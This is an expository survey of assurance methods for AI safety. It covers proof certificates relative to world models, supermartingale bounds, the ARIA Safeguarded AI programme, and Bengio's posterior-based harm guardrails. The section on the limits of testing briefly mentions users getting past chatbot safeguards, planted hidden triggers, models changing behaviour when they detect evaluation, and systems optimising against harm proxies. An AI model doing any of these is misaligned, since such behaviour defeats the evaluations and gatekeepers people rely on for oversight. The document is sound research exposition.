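# Formal proofs and calibrated probability estimates as assurance that an AI system is safe

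## What a safety assurance claims, and why testing alone cannot supply it

A safety assurance is a reasoned statement that a system will not cause unacceptable harm, or will do so only with a stated low probability. Regulators have long required such statements from the makers of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. Researchers are now studying how to make one for an AI system, and two research programmes propose to quantify it. Guaranteed-safe AI seeks a mathematical proof that a system meets a written safety requirement, relative to an explicit model of its surroundings. Scientist AI seeks to train a neural network to estimate probabilities without any stake in the answer, and then use it to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm. Since the early 1970s, software reliability engineers have studied the related problem of what a test record or a proof of correctness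 justifies believing about a program, and much of what they learned applies to both programmes.

### The parts of an assurance

Take the notice in a lift that allows eight passengers. The claim is that the cable will hold them. The evidence is a load test with heavier weights. The assumptions are that the cable has not corroded since the test and that eight passengers weigh roughly what the engineer supposed. An assurance for an AI system has the same parts, and doubt about the assumptions limits the figure that the claim can carry. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss this under the name of assumption coverage, the probability that an assumption actually holds. Their conservative rule is to suppose that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. Writing A for all the assumptions together, this gives

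P(failure) ≤ P(failure, given A) + P(A is false).

An engineer who has evidence for a failure probability of one in a million, but is only 99% sure of the assumptions behind it, can claim a failure probability no lower than about one in a hundred.

A lift does one thing, but an AI system that drives a car or gives advice affects its surroundings in many ways, so an assurance about it needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. A table that gives the braking distance for each speed and road surface is a very small world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that without a world model, a proof can cover only the relation between a system's inputs and outputs, not the outcomes, where harm occurs. For example, one could prove that a chatbot never prints a certain word, but not that its advice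 is harmless.

A *safety specification* states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable, for instance that a car always stops before the line at a red light. The *harm event* is the yes-or-no outcome whose probability the assurance has to bound, such as whether the car crossed the line on red during a given trip. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, write it as a variable H that equals 1 when harm occurs. In this formulation, harm can be defined in any way that gives a yes-or-no answer.

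Usually nobody knows which world model is right. A Bayesian keeps several candidates, called *theories*, and gives each a prior probability. The Bayesian then multiplies each prior by the probability of the observed data under that theory, and rescales the results to sum to one to get the *posterior*. Suppose a bag holds a fair coin and a coin with heads on both sides. Someone draws one without looking and tosses five heads in a row. Each theory has a prior of 1/2. The probability of five heads is 1/32 with the fair coin and 1 with the two-headed coin, so the posterior is 1/33 for the fair coin and 32/33 for the other.

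The same bag illustrates two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who knows the coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. This is *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world. Not knowing which coin came out of the bag is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and which more tosses will reduce. The distinction matters for safety because a 1% probability of harm can mean a gamble with known odds or a small suspicion that the action is certain to go wrong. In the second case, it is worth investigating before acting.

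*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Her audience can check this within a season. If she forecast only one-in-a-million events, they would need the outcomes of several million forecasts to check her calibration. The same difficulty makes testing alone insufficient.

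### What a clean test record can support

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three hundred clean trials give a bound of about one in a hundred. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials if one of them fails.

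A clean test record is easy to overrate. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without intervention, from which one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The 95% upper bound is higher, at three in a million by the rule of three, and a vehicle with a true rate of exactly one in a million would complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time. Dalrymple and colleagues caution that the conclusion also depends on its assumptions. If human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, the test miles no longer represent current driving conditions.

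Some industries need far lower failure rates than this. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements of fewer than one failure in a billion hours prompted the 1993 paper. Even at that rate, the probability of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

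Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian inference to estimate how likely a program is to keep working after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate and an observer with no prior opinion about it. The probability that the program will survive a further t hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a one in ten chance of surviving another 9,000. To reach a median time to failure of a billion hours, the observer has to watch the program run for a billion hours without failure, which is more than 100,000 years.

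An observer with a favourable prior needs less testing to reach the required confidence, but nearly all of that confidence then comes from the prior. In one of the paper's examples, the requirement is a median time to failure of a million hours and the budget allows a thousand hours of testing, so the observer must in effect believe the million-hour figure before the test begins. A developer's good record gives only limited support for such a belief. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even after ten successes out of ten, the next product has a one in twelve chance of falling short, and this assumes that it resembles the old ones, which nobody knows how to measure for software. The paper's assessment is that combining test results with the developer's record would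 help, but not dramatically.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They began with an objection that people still raise, that a failure probability seems meaningless for software because software does not wear out and is either correct or incorrect. They replied that the environment feeds the program unpredictable inputs, some of which trigger a fault, so errors arrive at random even though the code never changes. If each input triggers a failure with probability p and K inputs arrive per hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt).

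They then calculated how long the testing would take. A requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions implies a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. With one copy on test, the expected wait for the first failure is about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies it is 114 years, but they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system. Even after these waits, a single failure would be too little data for a confident estimate.

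Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the falling failure rate and found that it would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but that finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the trend flattens because faults that cause frequent failures tend to be removed early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

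The NASA paper makes an exception for systems that receive few inputs in service and whose inputs testers can replay quickly. At one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. This bears on AI because a developer can prompt thousands of copies of a language model at once, so three million trials may be quite practical where a program can grade the answers. However, Butler and Finelli warn that deciding whether an output was correct often takes longer than producing it. That warning applies quite strongly to an AI agent that works for hours on a task whose effects appear later.

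The more serious problem is the assumption that the trials resemble use. Dalrymple and colleagues note that testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release and that users got around its safeguards within a day. Attackers do not sample prompts from the distribution the tester had in mind. A developer or intruder may also have planted a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. The system may also distinguish testing from use. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. Increasing n does not fix this, because the trials then measure how the system behaves under test rather than in use.

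### An inequality that both programmes use

An assurance that does better than testing has to cover occasions that nobody has observed, including an unlimited run of future ones. Both programmes can do this with a result about *supermartingales* that Jean Ville proved in 1939. A supermartingale is a random quantity that does not rise on average from one step to the next, whatever has happened so far. If it can never be negative, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k.

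For example, suppose a gambler enters a casino with £100, cannot borrow, and plays only games that are fair or tilted against her. Her chance of ever reaching £1,000 is at most one in ten, however she varies her stakes and however long she stays. If it were higher, she could stop on reaching £1,000 and would leave with more than £100 on average, since she can never leave with less than zero. Games that never favour her cannot produce an average gain.

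A proof can bound the chance that a system ever enters an unsafe state by giving each state a danger score. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the conditions for systems controlled by neural networks. The score must never be negative, it must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and from any state that is not unsafe, its expected value at the next step must be no higher than its current value. The chance of ever entering an unsafe state is then at most the starting score. If the score starts at 0.01, it would have to grow at least a hundredfold before the system could enter an unsafe state, so the chance is at most 1%.

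Finding a suitable score is the hard part. Researchers train a neural network to meet the conditions on sampled states, and a separate verifier then searches for states where the conditions fail. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks (2023)* applies this idea to programs with random steps, and also trains the network to make the starting score as small as possible, which tightens the bound. *Training with Hard Constraints (2026)* uses a certificate that guarantees a probability of at least 1 − 1/β of reaching a goal before an unsafe region, where β is a lower bound on the score inside that region. These guarantees hold for the equations of motion and the noise in the model. If real sensors are noisier than the model allows, the score may rise on average, in which case the bound no longer holds.

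The inequality also applies to Bayesian beliefs. Bengio and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that one divided by the posterior probability of the true theory is a supermartingale when the data come from that theory. In the coin example, suppose the coin is fair. Its prior is 1/2, so the quantity starts at 2. Heads lowers the posterior of the fair coin to 1/3 and raises the quantity to 3, while tails proves that the coin is fair and lowers the quantity to 1, so the average is still 2. An unlucky run of heads can mislead the observer, but Ville's result limits the probability of this. The five heads above lowered the posterior of the fair coin from 1/2 to 1/33, a factor of 16.5, and the probability of a fall that large is at most 1/16.5, or about 6%. The actual chance of five opening heads is about 3%.

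With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, however much data arrives. If its prior is one in a thousand, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below one in twenty thousand. A cautious system can therefore keep considering every theory whose posterior is above such a floor, and act on the most alarming of them. The argument fails if the true theory has a prior of zero, because no amount of evidence can raise it.

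In a certificate, the probability 1/k measures chance within a given world model, while in the Bayesian result it measures the chance that the data mislead a learner who does not know which model is right.

### Two programmes with an author in common

In a 2024 position paper, Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen co-authors set out the guaranteed-safe programme, which has three components: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces an auditable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be an absolute proof of safety, a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on the right bound as computation grows. The programme does not require anyone to understand the AI system's internals. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with bridge-building before it had a theory. They report that about a quarter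 of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Scientist AI is the programme of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues at LawZero, a research organisation he founded. They want to train a predictor to approximate the posterior probabilities of statements about the world, given a fixed body of data, without letting the consequences of its answers influence its training. Other code would use the predictor to estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause a specified harm, and would block the action if the risk was too high. In their 2026 paper, they call such a predictor honest, meaning calibrated, fair and non-strategic. They acknowledge that an honest predictor can be wrong, and they state their safety result relative to the posterior, not the actual world.

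Bengio also co-wrote the guaranteed-safe paper, which lists his 2024 proposal among the central examples of its approach. Both programmes can output a probability, but they differ in what it is based on. Suppose a laboratory robot is about to heat a flask, and the stated risk of explosion is one in a million. With a proof certificate, that figure is deduced from reaction equations that somebody wrote down or approved, and a small program can check the deduction, so the figure is as reliable as the equations. With a Scientist AI, the figure is a neural network's estimate of what the data support, either averaged over many possible sets of equations or taken from the plausible set that gives the highest risk. Its reliability depends on how closely the trained network approximates the posterior, and on whether the correct equations were among the candidates.

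## The case for proof certificates relative to a world model

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A finished sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve. A *proof certificate* is a machine-checkable object showing that a system meets a specification relative to a stated world model, and its advocates want to use the same difference in effort. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a proof is much harder to find than to recognise, and point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof. An AI system could therefore write a proof too long for anyone to read, and people could still rely on the conclusion if they trusted the checker, the specification and the world model.

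In the design Dalrymple and colleagues describe, a verifier must approve each of the AI system's outputs before it takes effect, so the system's internals can stay opaque. They argue that writing down how the world works may be easier than explaining how a capable system makes its choices. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but a program that plays chess well is far more complex. They concede that only experience in each field will show which is easier.

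They also argue that a developer who relies on thorough testing has to pay for it again with each new system, and so has a reason to cut corners. Good specifications and general methods of proof would work for many systems, so verifying each new one would cost much less.

Several of the co-authors had already proposed versions of this approach. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want to start with simple hardware, such as sensors and memory chips with physics-based proofs, and build larger systems whose proofs rely on those of their parts. Sanjit Seshia's group works on systems that contain neural networks and recommends specifying the safety of the whole system, because one can define a collision mathematically but not what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. Stuart Russell aims to prove that a system benefits people. Christian Szegedy proposed training AI on the mathematical literature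 until it could turn informal statements into formal ones and prove them.

### What counts as a guarantee

Definition 3.1 of the 2024 paper covers all of these proposals. An AI system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce together, under three conditions:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
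2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, an asymptotic guarantee (one that holds in the limit of unlimited computation) or something comparable.
3. The world model covers all future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification and, where feasible, overestimates the range of what could happen.

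An appendix restates this in symbols. A policy π gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything the system has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of the harm event, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the verifier's result is in a permissible range, such as below one in a million.

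The model returns a *set* of distributions because some uncertainty, which economists call Knightian, has no agreed probability. If nobody can say how likely a pedestrian is to step into the road, the model can include both possibilities without weighting them, and the verifier has to show that the car is safe in either case. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment for human behaviour, since an accurate model of a person would itself amount to a general AI system.

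Definition 3.1 also allows asymptotic guarantees and a probability distribution over world models, such as a Bayesian learner's posterior. Bengio's proposal uses both, so part of the disagreement between advocates of proofs and advocates of posteriors is about which kind of guarantee within the definition is good enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Their scale for world models has six levels.

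| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough credence to models written by scientists |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited |
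| 4 | Models of real phenomena, with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world |

A sound abstraction can omit detail but must include every possible outcome. Level 5 suits properties that do not depend on the surroundings, such as two programs always giving the same output. The paper places a learned posterior over theories at level 2, or at level 4 if the theories pass further checks. One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

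The scale for verifiers has eleven levels.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests that allows comparison between systems |
| 3 | Tests generated at random from templates, plus the best automated evaluations |
| 4 | An automated search for failures that adapts its inputs to the system's responses |
| 5 | The same search with access to the system's internal states |
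| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Level 6 combined with a search that starts where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | Level 7 with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

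*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10, but its definition of guaranteed safe AI, Definition 3.1, also admits asymptotic guarantees. A method that converges on the right answer only in the limit is at level 6 or 7, and its user cannot tell how far the result is from that limit. A neural network that approximates a posterior can therefore count as guaranteed safe under Definition 3.1 without meeting the paper's standard for a strong guarantee.

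A third scale for specifications runs from none at all, through hand-written rules for narrow properties, to a complete statement of everything people might want in every context. Engineers routinely write narrow specifications for automatic controllers, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to formalise. A measurable stand-in for harm may also stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises against it. The authors therefore require that a system be able to satisfy a specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further.

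### A certificate to check by hand

Suppose a machine is always in one of four states: Normal, Warning, Harm or Stop. Once it enters Harm or Stop, it stays there. The world model is a table of the probabilities of its next state.

| From | to Normal | to Warning | to Harm | to Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Warning | 0.90 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.099 |

The specification is that a machine starting in Normal should reach Harm with probability at most 0.0002, however long it runs. The certificate is a danger score V for each state:

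V(Normal) = 0.00011, V(Warning) = 0.0011, V(Harm) = 1, V(Stop) = 0.

The scores are never negative and Harm scores 1, so it remains to check that the expected score never rises, which takes one line of arithmetic per state:

- From Normal: 0.90 × 0.00011 + 0.01 × 0.0011 + 0.09 × 0 = 0.000099 + 0.000011 = 0.00011, which equals V(Normal).
- From Warning: 0.90 × 0.00011 + 0.001 × 1 + 0.099 × 0 = 0.000099 + 0.001 = 0.001099, which is below V(Warning) = 0.0011.

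The machine never leaves Harm or Stop once it enters them, so its score stays constant there. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a machine starting in Normal ever reaches Harm is at most 0.00011, or about one in 9,000, so the machine meets the specification. To support the same bound by testing, an engineer would need about 27,000 complete runs without harm.

Finding the scores took more work than checking them. Let h be the true probability of eventually reaching Harm from each state. From Normal, h(Normal) = 0.90 h(Normal) + 0.01 h(Warning), so h(Normal) is a tenth of h(Warning). From Warning, h(Warning) = 0.90 h(Normal) + 0.001, which gives h(Warning) = 0.001/0.91, or about 0.001099. Rounding these values up gives the certificate. If they were rounded down to V(Normal) = 0.0001 and V(Warning) = 0.001, the expected score after one step from Warning would be 0.00109, which is higher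 than 0.001, and a checker would reject the certificate. The check is the same whether the scores came from algebra, a lucky guess or an untrustworthy AI system.

The example can also include an operator whose behaviour nobody can predict, and who may press a stop button whenever the machine is in Warning. Pressing it sends the machine to Stop, where the score is 0, so the condition holds whether or not the operator presses it. The bound of 0.00011 therefore holds however the operator behaves, with no estimate of how attentive operators are, though it still depends on the numbers in the table.

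### Finding certificates for larger systems

For systems with a finite number of states, a probabilistic model checker automates this algebra. It builds a table of all reachable states, writes one equation for each, and solves them. The difficulty is the number of states, since a system of twenty components with four states each has about 1.1 trillion combinations.

Physical systems move through a continuum of positions and speeds, so no table can list their states. Engineers instead look for a formula that covers them all. A *barrier function* assigns every state a number, which is negative wherever the system may start and positive wherever it is unsafe. Under the equations of motion, this number can never rise through zero. If such a function exists, the system can never reach an unsafe state from an allowed starting state. A Lyapunov function is a related certificate for stability, similar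 to the total energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction, which falls until the ball rests at the bottom.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann distinguishes classical certificates, such as barrier functions, from neural ones, such as supermartingales represented by trained networks. Writing a certificate by hand is infeasible for many systems, but training one is feasible. Each failure that the verifier finds becomes an example for the next round of training, until the verifier proves that none remain.

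The verifier's work grows quickly with the size of the system. If it divides the range of each variable into 100 intervals, it has 10,000 cells to check for a pendulum with two variables and 10²⁴ for a robot with twelve. Cleverer methods avoid checking every cell, but published neural certificates have mostly been for control problems with a handful of variables. Seshia's group tries to reduce the work by splitting the system into components. A tool infers a contract for each component, which states the assumptions about its inputs and the guarantees about its outputs, and the engineer then proves each contract separately.

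Proofs about conventional software have gone much further. Programmers have verified the operating-system kernel seL4, the C compiler CompCert and a cryptographic library. In its HACMS programme, the American defence research agency DARPA put verified components, including seL4, into real vehicles, and Ammann reports that they held up under sustained attack by hired hackers, even in a manned helicopter. But people wrote these programs to be provable. Guaranteed-safe AI ultimately needs proofs about how a large neural network behaves in open surroundings, and none of these proofs covers that.

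### What AI-written proofs cost

Verified software has stayed rare because expert labour is expensive and the effort has scaled badly with program size. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would do much of this work. They argued that an AI system would carry little risk if it were trained only on mathematics and computer science and could act only by adding facts to a library of checked theorems.

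General-purpose models have since learned to do a good deal of it. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis at MIT, gave models 423 formal specifications in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs that a small program can check. For each one, a model had to write code and a proof that the code met the specification. The models succeeded much more often when they could see the checker's response, search Lean's mathematical library and try again. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the set with up to 50 calls per task. Having one model direct several others solved more problems of intermediate difficulty with less computation, but a single model working without interruption did better on the hardest problems.

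Tegmark, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe paper, supervised the thesis, but accepting the result requires little trust in him or his student, since Lean checks each proof. It is less clear what the result implies for larger programs. Yao still describes verified code as too expensive for most production use and calls for harder benchmarks drawn from modern software. Companies report progress on verifying such software. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* relays a claim by the AI company Harmonic that its agent fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved a faster version equivalent to the original.

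When proofs become easy to produce, the difficulty shifts to the specification. Suppose someone asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI system could easily prove that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. This omission is easy to spot in a case as simple as sorting. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, most of what people have to trust will be the specifications and the assumptions around them, and that these will need careful human review.

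AI-written proofs have also done little to improve world models. Proving that a sorting program is correct takes almost no knowledge of the world, but proving that a robot will not injure anyone takes a model of robots, rooms and people. None of Yao's tasks tests whether AI can write a trustworthy model of this kind.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was meant to be the largest test of these ideas. It has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Work began in mid-2024 with three parts: tools for writing world models, specifications and certificates; AI systems trained to use the tools; and demonstrations in physical settings such as energy grids and supply chains. Dalrymple hoped the demonstrations would help build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world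 only through a verifier acting as gatekeeper.

ARIA has since dropped much of this. ARIA (2025) had invited bids for a single £18 million grant to carry out all the AI training, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. It then cancelled the competition and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought the required abilities would soon arrive without the programme's help, and that the competition would more likely than not have ended with no winner.

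It also called off the next funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme page, it did this because the original plan assumed developers might not release dangerous AI openly, an assumption that turned out to be wrong. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. In her revised plan, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient.

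The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its tooling budget is fully committed. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some theory teams that have finished and others that are continuing, including Mirco Giacobbe's at the University of Birmingham, which works on supermartingale certificates. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles and stating their assumptions about attackers. The earlier projects on physical applications continue to their scheduled end. In one of them, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

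ARIA's stated reasons for the change concern the speed of AI progress and the state of politics, so the change does not show that certificates for AI in the physical world are impossible. But the programme now focuses on areas where world models are easiest to write. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple named as his leading candidate for a first demonstration, needs a description of network traffic and of what an attacker can do, but no model of human bodies or markets. No one has yet tested whether an AI system that manages a power grid can be certified, and the programme may end without doing so.

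### Whether anyone can model the physical world

Andrew Dickson made the main objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that a proof is about symbols, so it guarantees something about the world only to the extent that the model resembles the world. In his view, the systems through which AI could do the most damage, such as human bodies and societies, are too complex to model closely, and predicting them would require measurements of their starting conditions that nobody can make.

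Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They believe current physics is accurate enough for the purpose, but add that even perfect physics would not be enough to predict whether a molecule is poisonous, because the answer depends on the contents of human cells. They would infer such facts from data and allow for the remaining uncertainty.

They make three replies to the general objection. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and the strength of the guarantee will then reflect it. For example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This rule is sound, but the guarantee it gives can be weak. If ε is one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is about 90%, far below what aviation demands.

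Proponents also reply that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably in the real world, so if dangerous systems are possible, accurate world models must be possible too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a system can cause harm by predicting the results of one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

The last reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, which may be wrong, and that "a world model simply makes these assumptions explicit". This seems right, and it is an answer to anyone who rejects proofs in favour of testing, since testers also assume that future conditions will resemble the test. But the explicit assumptions may still be too inaccurate to support a useful probability estimate.

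How hard it is to build the world model depends on the specification. The 2024 paper describes an AI system that screens requests for synthetic DNA and rejects any sequence that could harm human health. Its world model would have to cover how molecular structure relates to disease, which is most of biology. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. This would require a list of forbidden sequences and a model of the machine, which engineers could build today. The guarantee is narrower, because a dangerous sequence missing from the list would get through. Security specialists seem to value such narrow guarantees. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of work by importance, and formal verification of security properties, such as preventing an AI system from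 sending data out without permission, came ninth.

### A claimed limit from information theory

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) raises a different objection, that formal verification must fail for some safe behaviour no matter how good the models or how fast the computers. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will print it.

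Hasan writes each action of an AI system as a string x that contains the input, the output and the policy the output must obey. P(x) is the statement that the output obeys the policy. The theorem covers any fixed proof system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. For every sufficiently large number n, such a system cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

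The proof is by contradiction and adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose that the system could prove such a statement for arbitrarily large n. A program could then go through all the proofs in order, stop at the first one of this form, and print the x that it mentions. The program would contain only the search procedure, which has a fixed length, and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write, so for large n it would be much shorter than n bits. It would therefore be a short description of x, which the system has proved to have no short description.

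The theorem is correct, but it does not support Hasan's stronger conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain complexity. The theorem rules out proving both that x obeys the policy and that x is complex, and a safety verifier needs to prove only the first. Suppose the policy is a speed limit of 30, and x records a speed of 25 along with a billion bits of random camera noise. Then x is extremely complex, but proving compliance only requires comparing 25 with 30. Whenever a computer can check a policy on a recorded case, an ordinary proof system can certify every compliant case by writing out the steps of the check.

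Hasan's remedy is to attach to each output a proof that the output complies. This is close to the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues that a verifier must approve outputs before they take effect. Hasan's remedy also conflicts with the stronger conclusion, because each proof has to be in some fixed system.

Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever do some forbidden thing. No verifier can therefore give the right verdict on every system a developer might submit. A verifier can still approve only the systems for which it has found a proof, though it will then reject some that are safe.

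## The case for bounding harm from a posterior over theories

A proof certificate depends on somebody writing, or at least approving, a world model and a definition of harm. Yoshua Bengio doubts that anyone can do either well enough. In his February 2024 blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he proposes that an AI system weigh all the theories that fit the evidence and reject any action that a plausible theory predicts will cause major harm. If the correct theory is among the plausible ones and predicts major harm, the system will reject the action, even though nobody knows which theory is correct.

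### Why one theory is not enough

Several theories can fit even unlimited data equally well. Suppose hospital records show that patients who take a certain drug die more often. The drug may be killing them, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest patients. Both theories can fit the records, but they predict different outcomes if an AI system prescribes the drug to everyone. Bengio points out that the usual training methods reward a neural network for fitting the data, so a network that settles on one explanation does as well as one that keeps both. The network can then be confidently wrong about whether an action is lethal.

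The definition of harm raises a similar problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that a foolproof specification might have to list exponentially many unacceptable behaviours. Legislators already face this problem when companies find legal ways to avoid taxes they were meant to pay. The paper considers the difficulty of specifying harm a weakness of formal certification, because a proof covers only the specification as written.

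The proposal also treats the meaning of the specification as uncertain. For example, an instruction telling a hospital robot not to disturb patients at night might forbid only noise, or it might also forbid moving a patient's call button out of reach. The system would keep every plausible reading and block an action that is too likely to violate any of them. Bengio suggests that people describe the harms they care about in ordinary language, perhaps through a democratic process, and that the system work out the possible readings from human culture as a whole. He advises against training it on labelled examples of harm, because a network could too easily fit the examples without learning the concept.

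This is an advantage over a hand-written specification, which commits everyone to one reading. But people then have to trust the system's understanding of what they wrote, which is harder to inspect than a formula.

The system also has to decide how to combine theories that disagree. Bengio and colleagues compare them to a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of harm works if most of them agree with the member who is right. If that member is in the minority, the average can understate the danger. Acting on the highest estimate is always safe, because the correct estimate cannot exceed it. Since real theories are not equally plausible, the method needs a rule for deciding which ones to include.

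The system would apply this rule before each action, using a *guardrail*, a component that blocks any action whose estimated risk exceeds a *release threshold*. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* contrasts this with safety tests, which are used to judge a system in general from a few special cases. He adds that most catastrophic scenarios get worse as AI becomes more powerful, while more computing power would bring these risk estimates closer to the true posterior.

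### A bound for independent observations

Bengio and six co-authors turned this idea into theorems in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, published in final form at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They assume *realizability*, meaning that the true theory is on the system's list and has a prior probability above zero. The list may be infinite but must be countable. Each theory assigns probabilities to observations and gives a probability that a proposed action will cause the harm event.

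The simplest case is independent and identically distributed data, like repeated tosses of the same coin. A 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob implies that, if no two theories make identical predictions about the data, the posterior probability of the true theory tends to 1 as observations accumulate. After some number of observations, N, the true theory therefore remains more probable than any other.

Write w for the posterior of a theory and h for the probability of harm it gives. Let T be the true theory, and let C be the theory with the largest product w × h, which makes it both fairly plausible and fairly alarming. Proposition 3.3 is that h(C) is at least as high as h(T) once N observations have arrived. The proof has two steps:

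- T has the largest posterior, so w(T) × h(C) ≥ w(C) × h(C).
- C has the largest product, so w(C) × h(C) ≥ w(T) × h(T).

Together these give w(T) × h(C) ≥ w(T) × h(T), and dividing by w(T) gives h(C) ≥ h(T). A guardrail can therefore use h(C) as an upper limit on the true risk.

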